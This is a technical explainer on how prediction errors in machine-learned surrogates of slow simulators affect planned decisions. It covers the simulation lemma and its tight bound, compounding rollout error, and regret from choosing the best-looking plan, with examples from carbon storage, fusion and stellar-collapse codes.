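# How errors in a learned surrogate model affect the decisions planned with it

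## Surrogate models, policies and returns

A surrogate model is a machine-learned model that gives roughly the same outputs as a slow computer simulation in a small fraction of the time. Depending on their field, authors also call such models emulators, proxies, metamodels, learned simulators or world models. Engineers train a surrogate on the results of hundreds or thousands of simulation runs, then use it for work that would take too many runs of the simulation itself, such as planning. In planning, a search program tries many courses of action on the surrogate and keeps the one with the best predicted result, which someone then carries out in the original simulation or in the world. Because the surrogate is only approximately right, the actual result can be worse than predicted, and another course of action might have done better.

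### Why a fast imitation is worth having

The simulator is the trusted but slow model that the surrogate imitates. In most engineering uses it solves physical equations, and underground flow is a typical case. Zingaro, Gracie and Leonenko (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Deep Learning Models for Geological Carbon Sequestration*, attribute the long computing times of reservoir simulators to the repeated solution of large systems of nonlinear equations, which arise from dividing the rock and the time span into small pieces. A single run of minutes or hours is manageable, but an optimisation may need hundreds of runs, and some statistical methods need millions.

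Lowering the pressure in an oil well quickly makes oil flow fast at first, but the growing stress on the rock makes the rock less permeable and reduces later production. In *Deep Learning-Accelerated Surrogate Optimization for High-Dimensional Well Control in Stress-Sensitive Reservoirs*, Valiyev, Cornelio and Jafarpour (2026) searched for the best sequence of about twenty pressure settings. The search took one to two days with a simulator and needed about 500 runs of 5 to 18 minutes each. Replacing the simulator with a neural network cut the search time to one to two minutes.

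The saving is larger still in *Multimodal Auto-regressive Transformer Surrogate for Modeling Variable Operations and Quantifying Uncertainty* (Han and Durlofsky, 2026), which studies carbon storage. The simulator takes about 13 minutes per run on 32 processor cores, while the surrogate predicts one quantity, such as the pressure at the observation wells, in 0.064 seconds on one graphics processor. Han and Durlofsky used the surrogate to find which models of the local geology agree with a set of measurements. This took 1.4 to 3.2 million evaluations, depending on the injection strategy, and 4 to 10 hours. Running the simulator 1.4 million times in sequence would take 34 years. In fusion research, the standard code for the plasma at the edge of a reactor often takes more than several hours per run. *Cycle-Consistent and Uncertainty-Aware Neural Surrogates for Tokamak Edge Plasmas* (Diaw, De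 Pascuale and colleagues, 2026) reports a surrogate that takes 16 milliseconds on a single processor core.

Such ratios leave out the time needed to make the surrogate. Han and Durlofsky trained theirs on 4,000 simulator runs, which would take about 36 days in sequence on one machine, and the training took another 14 hours. The total is still far less than 34 years. The gain is smaller when the simulator needs little computing time. For a simulated call centre, Ghasemloo, Eckman and Li (2026), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Training Using Simulation Surrogate Models*, report a saving of about fourfold, or up to tenfold if the surrogate's training time is ignored. Published ratios may also be wrong. Chen, Zheng and Ma (2024), in *ML-Based Optimization for CO2 Injection under Geomechanical Risks*, claim a speed-up of 80,000 for 600 injection runs, but their own timings of 1,200 hours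 and 9 minutes give 8,000.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

The terms used for planning problems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A small invented example is enough to introduce them.

Suppose a company wants to store carbon dioxide underground and can afford one injection well. The western site has better rock but lies near a fault that may leak. The eastern site has poorer rock and no fault. The *state* describes the situation at one moment: which wells exist, what the rock is like, and how much gas is trapped, still mobile or lost. An *action* is a choice the company can make in that state, such as drilling in the west or, later, setting the injection rate. The *transition*, which the simulator computes, is the change from one state to the next after an action. The *reward* is a score for each step. Here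 it is 1 point for every megatonne trapped during a decade, minus 10 points for every megatonne that leaks.

Rewards in the distant future usually count for less. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times its face value. The *return* of one run is the discounted total,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 per decade and a horizon of three decades, an eastern well that traps 3 megatonnes each decade has a return of 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 = 8.13 points. A western well that traps 4 megatonnes each decade has a return of 10.84 points if the fault does not leak. If 1 megatonne escapes through the fault in the third decade, the penalty is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 points and the return drops to 2.74.

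The company does not know which kind of fault it has, so it needs the *expected return*, the average over all possible runs, weighted by probability. If the fault leaks with probability 0.4, the western site has an expected return of 0.6 × 10.84 + 0.4 × 2.74 = 7.60. The eastern site is better by about half a point.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. "Drill in the east and inject at a constant rate" is a plan, a policy fixed in advance. "Inject at full rate until the pressure at the observation well passes a limit, then halve the rate" is a policy that responds to the state. *Efficient Geothermal Well-Control Optimization via Diffusion-Surrogate Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains responsive policies for a geothermal field. The state is a temperature map and a pressure map of the reservoir, an action sets the injection rates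 of four wells for the next 600 days, and the reward is the net present value earned in that time. *Optimizing Carbon Storage Operations for Long-Term Safety* (Wang, Corso and colleagues, 2023) also describes the siting of storage wells in terms of states, actions and rewards, but there the planner can measure the porosity of the rock only where there is a well.

The expected return of a policy π is J(π) in the simulator and Ĵ(π) in the surrogate. Valiyev and colleagues use the same symbols for the oil that a pressure plan yields. The goal is to find the policy with the highest J, but J takes a lot of computation, so the planner looks for the policy with the highest Ĵ instead. All losses from surrogate error come from this substitution.

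### Searching at decision time, training in advance

A planner can use a surrogate when a decision is due or beforehand. In decision-time planning, it starts from the current state, tries out sequences of actions on the surrogate and carries out the first action of the best sequence. Then it observes the new state and searches again. Model predictive control, a standard method in engineering, works like this, and so does the tree search Wang and colleagues use to place wells. In background planning, a learning algorithm trains a policy on the surrogate beforehand, and the policy then picks actions without any search. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives "online" and "offline" as alternative names for the two. A search can also run just once, before operation starts, and fix the whole plan, as in the oil well study.

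Dai and colleagues used background planning, training a policy entirely on the surrogate and then running it in the simulator, where it reached a normalised return of 2.01. The same algorithm trained directly on the simulator reached 2.17, and the best of five methods that search for a fixed plan reached 1.94. The surrogate-trained policy's return was therefore about 7 percent lower than the simulator-trained policy's, though some of that difference may be chance, since two training runs of the same algorithm seldom produce the same policy.

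Neither decision-time planning nor background planning is better in general. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that background planning does better in the classical versions, while decision-time planning can match or beat it in modern ones. Surrogate error enters the two methods at different points. A decision-time planner starts each search from an observed state, so prediction errors from earlier steps do not carry over. A policy trained in the background has the surrogate's errors built in before its first real action, unless someone trains it further on the simulator, as Ghasemloo and colleagues do.

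Surrogates also differ in what they predict. The network of Valiyev and colleagues takes in a whole pressure plan and predicts a single number, the total production. The surrogate of Dai and colleagues predicts only the next temperature and pressure maps, and the planner feeds these back in to get the maps after that. Running a surrogate on its own earlier outputs in this way is called a *rollout*. Responsive policies need a stepwise surrogate because they depend on the intermediate states.

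### Measures of accuracy

To judge a surrogate, its makers run the simulator on cases that they kept out of the training data and compare the outputs. Let yᵢ be the simulator's value in case i, ŷᵢ the surrogate's prediction, ȳ the mean of the simulator's values and N the number of cases. Three measures are common:

- mean absolute error, MAE = (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|
- root mean squared error, RMSE = √[(1/N) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)²]
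- coefficient of determination, R² = 1 − Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the prediction errors, in the units of the predicted quantity. The root mean squared error (RMSE) uses the same units but gives large errors more weight. If five predictions are each wrong by 2 megatonnes, both measures equal 2 megatonnes. If four are wrong by 1 megatonne and the fifth by 6, the MAE is still 2 but the RMSE rises to 2.8.

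R² compares the surrogate's errors with the spread of the simulator's values. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a surrogate that does no better than predicting the mean, and negative for one that does worse. It therefore depends on the test cases as well as the surrogate. An RMSE of 1 megatonne gives an R² of 0.99 if the outcomes have a standard deviation of 10 megatonnes, but 0 if the standard deviation is 1 megatonne. A planner who has already discarded the bad plans is choosing among plans with similar outcomes, so an R² of 0.99 over all plans is weaker evidence than it seems that the surrogate can rank the remaining plans correctly.

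The reported error also depends on how the test cases are chosen and counted. Diaw and colleagues set aside 152 of their 760 simulator runs for testing. They kept each run whole, because sharing a run's points between the training and test sets would have made the test too easy. Han and Durlofsky tested on 500 new runs, each with a random geology and injection strategy. Their median error was 0.028 for saturation, the share of the pore space that carbon dioxide fills, and between 0.2 and 5 percent for the other quantities. For saturation they counted only places where the simulator or the surrogate gave a value above 0.02, because the gas never reaches many locations and correct predictions of zero there would have lowered the average. Dai and colleagues computed the RMSE of their temperature and pressure maps over rollouts, which is a harder test than single steps because the errors accumulate.

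An average error also doesn't show where the errors occur. The fusion surrogate has a mean absolute error of 12 electronvolts in electron temperature, and an RMSE of only 1.3 percent of the full range. Most of the error occurs near the boundary of the confined plasma, where the temperature changes steeply. At the plates that receive the exhaust heat, the temperature can fall below 1 electronvolt, so an error of 12 electronvolts there would make the prediction worthless.

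### Surrogate error and simulator error

All of these figures compare the surrogate with the simulator. They don't measure how accurately the simulator represents the world, and a surrogate that copied it perfectly would also copy its faults.

*Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on MAST Upgrade, a British fusion device. The control system used neural networks trained on a physics solver to estimate how the plasma's shape responds to the currents in the magnets. In one discharge, the system completed the requested change of shape and then, at about 380 milliseconds, lost control of the shape near the entrance to the exhaust region. The simulation run before the discharge included the same networks but showed no such loss of control, so the networks' errors are unlikely to be the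 whole explanation. Amorisco and colleagues suggest that the real plasma may have responded differently from the modelled one, in a part of the shape that nothing was directly controlling at the time.

When Han and Durlofsky fit geological models to measurements, they add one term for instrument error and another for surrogate error, which they estimate from the surrogate's errors on the 500 test runs. They include no term for simulator error and don't need one, because their "measurements" come from a simulator run with noise added, but that term would matter at a real storage site.

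This report is about the gap between the surrogate and the simulator. The simulator counts as the truth, so J is the return it gives, even if a real reservoir would behave differently. Anyone with the simulator can measure this gap for any plan, whereas the outcome of a real storage project may not be known for centuries.

Wang and colleagues saw a modest difference in accuracy go with a large difference in return, and asked, "How accurate is accurate enough?" The two well sites show that average error alone cannot answer this. Suppose one surrogate is exact except that it predicts a leak of 0.6 megatonnes where the simulator gives 1. This raises the expected return of the western site from 7.60 to 8.90, above the eastern site's 8.13, so the company drills at the wrong site. A second surrogate undercounts the trapped gas by 0.4 megatonnes in every decade at both sites. Its mean absolute error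 is several times larger, but the eastern site still has the higher predicted return, 7.05 against 6.52. The company therefore needs to know what accuracy on held-out runs implies about the plan it will get by searching on the surrogate.

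## How prediction error changes the estimated value of a fixed policy

The *value gap* of a fixed policy π is J(π) − Ĵ(π), its expected return in the simulator minus its expected return in the surrogate. Because the policy is already chosen, no search favours policies that the surrogate overrates, and the gap depends only on how errors in single predictions add up over a run.

The surrogate that understates the leak has a value gap of −1.30 points at the western well site and none at the eastern one, and the surrogate that undercounts the trapped gas has a value gap of 1.08 points at both. These are errors in the reward, but a surrogate can also get the transition wrong. If it gives the fault a 0.3 probability of leaking where the simulator gives 0.4, it moves a probability of 0.1 from runs worth 2.74 points to runs worth 10.84, and the value gap is −0.1 × 8.10 = −0.81 points. The value gap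 from a transition error is the misplaced probability times the difference in value between the runs it belongs to and the runs it was moved to.

### The simulation lemma

The standard limit on the value gap is the *simulation lemma*. Kearns and Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), which analyses an algorithm that builds its surrogate by counting how often each action leads from one state to another. To find how many visits make that surrogate accurate enough, they proved that the estimated return of any policy over T steps is within ε of the truth if every reward and transition probability is accurate to about (ε/(N·T·G))², where N is the number of states and G is the largest return possible in T steps. The required accuracy becomes stricter only as a power of T, whereas no practical number of visits would be enough if it became stricter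 exponentially.

The number of states appears in this condition, which makes it hopeless for a reservoir model with many thousands of cells. Later authors therefore measure the error of the whole next-state distribution at once. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let P(s′|s) be the probability that the policy leads from state s to state s′ in one step of the simulator, with P̂(s′|s) for the surrogate. Two numbers describe the surrogate's accuracy:

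- ε_R is the largest error in the expected reward of any state.
- ε_T is the largest value, over all states s, of Σ |P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)|.

The sum in ε_T counts misplaced probability twice, once where the surrogate assigns too little and once where it assigns too much, so the misplaced share is ε_T/2. For example, if the simulator always stays in a state and the surrogate stays with probability 0.99, then ε_T = 0.02 and the surrogate misplaces 1 percent of the probability.

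Write V(s) for the expected return from state s onwards in the simulator and V̂(s) for the same quantity in the surrogate. Each is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R̂(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting γ Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′), gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = [R(s) − R̂(s)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

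The reward error R(s) − R̂(s) is at most ε_R. The sum containing P − P̂ is the cost of arriving in the wrong state. At most ε_T/2 of the probability is in the wrong place, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), the return of a run that earns 1 at every step, so this cost is at most γε_T/(2(1−γ)). The sum containing V − V̂ is the value gap that remains after the step. If D is the largest value gap from any state, that remainder is at most γD, and therefore

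D ≤ ε_R + γε_T/(2(1−γ)) + γD

Solving for D gives the modern form of the lemma:

D ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_T/(2(1−γ)²)

The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of steps that still count after discounting. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 steps. A reward error changes the estimated value by no more than its own size, so 100 errors of 0.01 add up to at most 1 point. A transition error can have a larger effect, because a run that enters the wrong state can lose all the reward it would have received afterwards, up to 100 points. The surrogate can make this mistake at each of about 100 steps, so the possible error in the estimated value grows with the square of the effective horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives this squared growth as the reason many methods keep their rollouts under about ten steps.

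### A tighter bound

The derivation overcounts misplaced probability, which matters over long horizons. At every step it adds another ε_T/2, as if none of the probability had been misplaced already. At 1 percent per step, the total reaches 100 percent after 100 steps and keeps growing. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the simplest fix, a cap, and bounds the drift after H steps by the smaller of Hε and 1.

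Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, track how much probability the surrogate still places in the same states as the simulator. They define the overlap of two distributions as the sum, over all states, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The overlap is 1 when the distributions agree and 0 when they share no state. Both runs start in the same state, so the overlap starts at 1. In each step, the surrogate sends at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlapping probability where the simulator sends it, so the overlap after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. If ε_T/2 is 1 percent, at most about 39 percent of the probability is misplaced after 50 steps and about 63 percent after 100, compared with 50 and 100 percent under the capped count.

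The value gap follows by adding up the rewards. On the overlapping part, the reward is off by at most ε_R. On the remainder it is off by at most 1. Discounting and summing over all steps gives

|V − V̂| ≤ Σ γᵗ [1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_T/2)ᵗ] = 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_T/2))

Lobel and Parr also show that this bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions, because a two-state example reaches it exactly. In the simulator, each state always leads back to itself. One state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other gives 0. The surrogate is correct except that it moves from the rewarding state to the other with a small probability at each step. With γ = 0.99, the true value of the rewarding state is 100. If the probability of the wrong move is 1 percent, the surrogate estimates 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. The table gives the results for other error rates, with exact rewards.

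| Probability misplaced per step | Surrogate's estimate (true value 100) | Value gap | Older bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 90.8 | 990 |

The two bounds nearly coincide for small errors because the older one is the linear approximation of the tight one. At an error of 1 percent, the older bound rules out almost nothing, since no value gap can exceed 100.

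In the example, transition error acts like extra discounting. Discounting by 0.99 is equivalent to a 1 percent chance at each step that the run ends. The surrogate's false exit adds another 1 percent, which halves the run's expected length and therefore its value. The size of the effect depends on the horizon. If a surrogate misplaces 0.1 percent of the probability per step, the value gap is 0.09 out of 10 points at γ = 0.9, 9 out of 100 at γ = 0.99, and 500 out of 1,000 at γ = 0.999. The gap grows a hundredfold between γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, as the square implies, then grows more slowly because little probability remains to misplace.

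### What a worst-case bound predicts

This bound holds for every policy, including untried ones. With γ = 0.9 and 0.1 percent of the probability misplaced in each prediction, no policy's estimated value is wrong by more than 0.09 points out of 10. The limit doubles for a policy chosen using the surrogate, because the proof then applies the lemma to two policies, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023). The bound also shows how much a longer horizon can increase the error.

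It doesn't predict the value gap of a particular surrogate and policy. "Tight" means that some simulator and surrogate reach the bound, and most pairs stay well below it. The reason is visible in an exact version of the lemma, which Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, uses:

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = γ/(1−γ) × the average of Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V̂(s′)

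The average covers the states that the policy visits in the simulator, with discounted weights. Jamieson's University of Washington lecture on statistical reinforcement learning gives a matrix version of the same identity. An error in a state that the policy never reaches contributes nothing to the average. Errors keep their signs, so overestimates can offset underestimates. Reward errors behave the same way. If a surrogate's reward is alternately 0.01 too high and 0.01 too low, the value gap with γ = 0.99 is 0.005 points, while the lemma's upper bound is 1 point. If the reward is always 0.01 too high, the gap is 1 point, even though the mean absolute error, RMSE and maximum error are the same in both cases.

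ε_T is a maximum over all states and actions, so a sample of test runs is not enough to measure it. Luo and colleagues give a second version of the lemma that replaces it with the average error on the training data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree and grows as they separate. This version adds a penalty for the difference between the policy in question and the policy that collected the data. It is easier to check but much looser. For γ = 0.99, an average KL divergence of 0.0001 and a policy identical to the one that collected the data, the limit is 140 points, although the largest possible return is 100. A limit of 10 points would require a divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Engineers who need a figure for their own surrogate will usually learn more from running the policy in the simulator a few times than from this limit.

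### Rollouts in continuous states

The lemma as it stands is useless for most physical simulators, because they are deterministic and have continuous states. If the simulator gives a temperature of 80.00 degrees and the surrogate gives 80.01, the error is negligible, but the two distributions share no state, so the surrogate puts all of its probability on the wrong state.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that probability must be moved to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. For two deterministic predictions, this is the distance between them, here 0.01 degrees.

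The growth of the error then depends on the *Lipschitz constant* L of the step function f, which maps each state to the next. L is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Let ε be the largest one-step error of the surrogate f̂, and let eₜ be the distance between the surrogate's state ŝₜ and the simulator's state sₜ after t steps. The next distance has two sources:

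eₜ₊₁ = |f̂(ŝₜ) − f(sₜ)| ≤ |f̂(ŝₜ) − f(ŝₜ)| + |f(ŝₜ) − f(sₜ)| ≤ ε + L·eₜ

The new one-step error adds ε, and the step stretches the distance that was already there by a factor of at most L. Starting from e₀ = 0, the distance is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two, and after t steps

eₜ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵗ⁻¹) = ε(Lᵗ − 1)/(L − 1)

With ε = 0.01 and t = 50, the limit is about 11.6 for L = 1.1 but only about 0.1 for L = 0.9. At L = 1 the errors add up to 0.5. After 100 steps, the limit for L = 1.1 is about 1,400, while the limit for L = 0.9 is still about 0.1, because it can never exceed ε/(1−L) = 0.1. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three regimes for surrogates that predict a compressed internal state. Researchers call the growth of error in rollouts *compounding error*. The one-step error alone does not determine whether this growth is explosive,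 steady or almost absent.

Asadi and colleagues prove that L can be the constant of either the simulator or the surrogate, whichever is smaller, because the argument works in both directions. When both are linear and deterministic, the errors can reach the limit. Forcing the surrogate to be smooth can lower L, but Luo and colleagues point out that a surrogate much smoother than its simulator cannot imitate it well, so ε rises. The formula also assumes a fixed sequence of actions. If the policy responds to the state, each action depends on the current state and affects the next one, so the relevant L is that of the policy and process together. A controller that steers a process back to a set point can bring L below 1 even if the process's trajectories would diverge without it.

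For the value gap, Asadi and colleagues treat a surrogate with exact rewards, where the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance between states. The limit is

|V − V̂| ≤ γKε/((1−γ)(1−γL))

provided that γL is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, K = 1 and ε = 0.01, this gives 9 points for L = 0.9 and 99 points for L = 1. For L = 1.1 there is no limit at all, because the errors grow faster than the discount shrinks them.

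### A simulation that ended within two steps

In *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, Thümmler and Kuroda (2026) report a surrogate that passed the usual tests but failed in a rollout. Their simulator follows the collapse of a star of 9.6 solar masses. At every step, in every grid cell, one routine computes how neutrinos and matter exchange energy and momentum. The equations are *stiff* (very fast and slow processes interact), so the routine has to solve them by repeated approximation. Thümmler and Kuroda trained a neural network on 2.74 million recorded calls of this routine. On held-out data, the network reached an R² of 0.98 for the electron fraction, the number of electrons per nuclear particle, and between 0.87 and 0.94 for the other quantities. When they replaced the routine with the network, the simulation ended within two steps.

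The failure came from the network's predictions of the matter's energy. In 59 percent of the recorded steps the energy does not change at all, and it never changes by more than 0.03 percent. The network's typical error was about 5,500 times the typical true change. The simulator then calculates density and temperature from the energy, which magnifies the error. An energy error of 5 percent makes the density fall a hundredfold within a step or two. In the formula, L was very large in one direction, and R² does not distinguish between directions. Thümmler and Kuroda removed this failure by having the network predict the electron fraction and the entropy instead, and using the known equations of the star's matter to calculate the energy. The simulation then ran for 102 steps.

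The whole collapse takes 53,203 steps, but the improved version stopped short because the network's states slowly drifted away from the training data. Their typical distance from the data reached 73 times that between neighbouring recorded states, and entropy reached 62, compared with a maximum of 7.8 in the data. Penalizing the network's output for responding strongly to the values fed back into it lengthened the runs by about 36 percent without changing one-step accuracy, as the rollout formula implies for a lower L at the same ε. Together with extra training on states from the network's own runs, the penalty raised median survival over five trainings to 1,086 steps.

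A run that doesn't crash can still be wrong. In one test, Thümmler and Kuroda used the exact routine for 99.88 percent of the cell updates and the network for the rest. The simulation ran for 6,000 steps without crashing. The central density stayed within 0.2 percent of the correct value for about 600 steps, then drifted away linearly, ending 19.9 percent too low. Random errors would have partly cancelled, but these were consistently in the same direction, so they added up as in the case L = 1.

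Accuracy on held-out data did not predict how many steps a network would survive. Thümmler and Kuroda found no relation between one-step error and survival among fourteen networks once they separated those trained on a narrow region of the star from those trained on all of it. Two versions of one network differed by 3 percent in one-step error and survived 56 and 397 steps. Rounding alone could cause a gap in survival that large. Two implementations of the same trained network agreed to about fifteen decimal places per call, yet one ran past 2,000 steps and the other stopped at step 293. A difference that small has to grow by roughly 12 percent per step to become large in 293 steps.

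The study covers one code and mostly one star, with no planner or reward. It still suggests a risk for planning, because an expected return calculated from such rollouts would be based on states the simulator never produces.

### Whether compounding comes from the surrogate or from its training

Textbooks usually treat compounding error as a property of surrogates that take their own output as input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for how the error grows and lists short rollouts among the usual responses. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

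Jiang disputes this diagnosis. He describes the error in the simulation lemma as growing only linearly with the horizon, which he considers the best possible with data on single steps. This is consistent with the square derived above, because he divides the gap by the largest possible return, which itself grows with the horizon, and so removes one of the two factors. In his view, learning a surrogate should then be no worse than learning a policy directly from data, and the error of many direct methods grows faster with the horizon. If surrogates do badly in practice, he argues, the likely cause is the *loss*, the measure of error that training minimises.

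The lemma needs a small ε_T, which maximum likelihood training can provide. This training selects the surrogate that gives the observed next states the highest probability. Given enough data and a class of surrogates that includes the true dynamics, it makes the KL divergence small, and a KL divergence of 0.0002 guarantees that the surrogate misplaces at most 1 percent of the probability. Most neural surrogates, however, predict one next state and minimise its squared distance to the observed one, so they can misplace all the probability.

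For the western well, the simulator gives a leak of 1 megatonne with probability 0.4 and otherwise none. The deterministic surrogate with the smallest squared error predicts 0.4 megatonnes in every run, a leak the simulator never produces. The surrogate still gives the correct expected return, 7.60, because the penalty is proportional to the leak. But a policy that shuts the well once 0.5 megatonnes have escaped does so with probability 0.4 in the simulator and never in the surrogate. Jiang cites similar evidence from video games, where surrogates trained on pixels produced screens that the game cannot show, and their predictions often deteriorated afterwards.

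Jiang adds that squared error is a sound choice if nearby states have similar values. How similar they are depends on the Lipschitz constant L. If one step stretches distances by at most a factor of L and the reward changes by at most K per unit of distance, then the value changes by at most K/(1−γL) per unit. Putting this into Jiang's identity gives γKε/((1−γ)(1−γL)), the same limit that Asadi and colleagues reach by following the rollout step by step. The two accounts describe the same problem, one as a faulty loss and the other as a growing rollout error, and neither gives a limit once γL reaches 1.

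Several results support Jiang's claim that training matters. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) proves that maximum likelihood combined with suitably cautious or optimistic planning gives losses that hardly depend on the horizon, although this planning is computationally infeasible. Luo and colleagues describe surrogates that learn to make whole runs resemble the simulator's, which removes one of the two horizon factors from the model error term. This requires more data, and the penalty for leaving the data-collecting policy still grows with the square of the horizon. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that further progress has to come from the learning objective because Lobel and Parr's bound is already tight.

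*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) used rollouts of 64 to 512 steps and matched the leading methods, most of which keep rollouts short, across 33 benchmark datasets. It limited errors with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling inside the network, and with a rule that ends a rollout when several surrogates disagree too much. Versions with short rollouts failed because they relied more heavily on a learned estimate of all later rewards, which was far too high. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces such an estimate to 37 percent of its value after 100 steps and to less than 1 percent after 500.

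A surrogate that predicts every future step directly is not always more accurate than a one-step surrogate used in a rollout. *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (Somalwar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares the two for stable linear systems. The one-step surrogate ends up more accurate when its input contains the full state, meaning everything that matters for the next step, because the direct surrogate has many more parameters to learn, but the direct surrogate can be much more accurate when part of the state is hidden.

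Jiang shows that another loss can fail to identify the true model. The game-playing program MuZero popularized this loss, which trains a surrogate on the rewards it predicts over several steps and ignores whether the states in between are right. In one of Jiang's examples, a random draw leads to one of two states that reward opposite actions. The true model has an expected loss of 1/2, since its random draw often differs from the one in the data. A false model that always predicts a reward of 1/2 has a loss of only 1/4, so training selects the false model, under which the best policy's estimated value is 1/2 instead of 1. Jiang also constructs a deterministic case in which only one particular sequence of H actions can distinguish a false model from the true one. Random data contain that sequence with probability (1/2)ᴴ, about one in a million for 20 steps.

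For deterministic physical simulators, changing the loss is likely to help less than Jiang's argument suggests. Maximizing likelihood under a normal distribution of fixed width is equivalent to minimizing squared error, and no network reproduces a pressure field exactly, so ε_T stays near its maximum whatever the loss. The remaining options are to choose predictable quantities, as Thümmler and Kuroda did with the energy, and to keep the surrogate from magnifying its own errors. If nearby states diverge in the simulator, they must also diverge in an accurate surrogate, so only a smaller one-step error or a shorter rollout will reduce the gap.

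## How choosing the best-looking plan turns error into regret

For policies fixed in advance, value gaps can be positive or negative, and they may average out to zero over many policies. But a planner picks the policy with the highest predicted return, which can be highest because the policy is good or because the surrogate overestimates its return.

### Regret and disappointment

Let π* be the policy with the highest expected return in the simulator, and π̂ the one with the highest expected return in the surrogate, which the planner chooses. Two numbers describe how the choice turns out:

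- regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)
- disappointment = Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)

Regret compares two policies in the simulator, while disappointment compares two estimates for the chosen policy, so it equals that policy's value gap with the sign reversed. Regret is never negative, but disappointment is negative when the chosen policy does better than predicted. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) uses "regret" to mean disappointment as defined here.

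Suppose that plans A, B and C have expected returns of 10, 8 and 2 in the simulator. The table shows what happens with three different surrogates.

| Predictions for A, B, C | Mean absolute error | Plan chosen | Disappointment | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, 13, 7 | 5 | A | 5 | 0 |
| 10, 8, 11 | 3 | C | 9 | 8 |
| 7, 8, 2 | 1 | B | 0 | 2 |

The surrogate that adds 5 to every plan has the largest mean absolute error, yet it leads to the best plan. The surrogate that is wrong only about C leads to the worst plan. The surrogate that predicts too low a score for A has the smallest error, but it leads to a plan 2 points worse than the best. That plan scores exactly the 8 points predicted, so the planner can't tell from the result that a better plan was available.

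Regret is harder to measure than disappointment. Running the chosen plan in the simulator gives the disappointment, but regret also requires J(π*), and finding π* would take the long simulator search that the surrogate was meant to replace.

### Splitting regret into three parts

Adding and subtracting the two predictions splits regret into three parts:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

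The bracket that contains only π* is the amount by which the surrogate underrates the best policy. The bracket with two predictions is never positive, because no policy has a higher prediction than π̂. The bracket that contains only π̂ is the disappointment. With the predictions 10, 8 and 11, the split is 0 − 1 + 9 = 8, so the regret comes from overrating C. With the predictions 7, 8 and 2, it is 3 − 1 + 0 = 2, so the regret comes from underrating A. When the surrogate overrates every policy by 5, the errors cancel and the split is −5 + 0 + 5 = 0.

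If no value gap is larger than D in either direction, each of the two error brackets is at most D, so regret is at most 2D. Regret can come very close to this limit. With D = 1, the surrogate may predict 9 for a plan worth 10 and 9.01 for a plan worth 8.01. The planner then picks the second plan, and regret is 1.99. The simulation lemma's limit doubles for the same reason when a policy is chosen on the surrogate. In Lobel and Parr's version with γ = 0.99, regret is at most 18 points out of 100 if the surrogate misplaces 0.1 percent of the probability per step, and at most 99 points if it misplaces 1 percent.

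The limit also implies that the planner is certain to choose the best plan if that plan leads every other by more than 2D. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, 2026) lists this rule among the known results it builds on. In the carbon storage example, the eastern well site leads by 0.53 points, so the planner will choose it with any surrogate whose value gaps are below 0.26 points at both sites. Larger gaps can also be harmless, as with the surrogate that undercounts the trapped gas equally at both sites.

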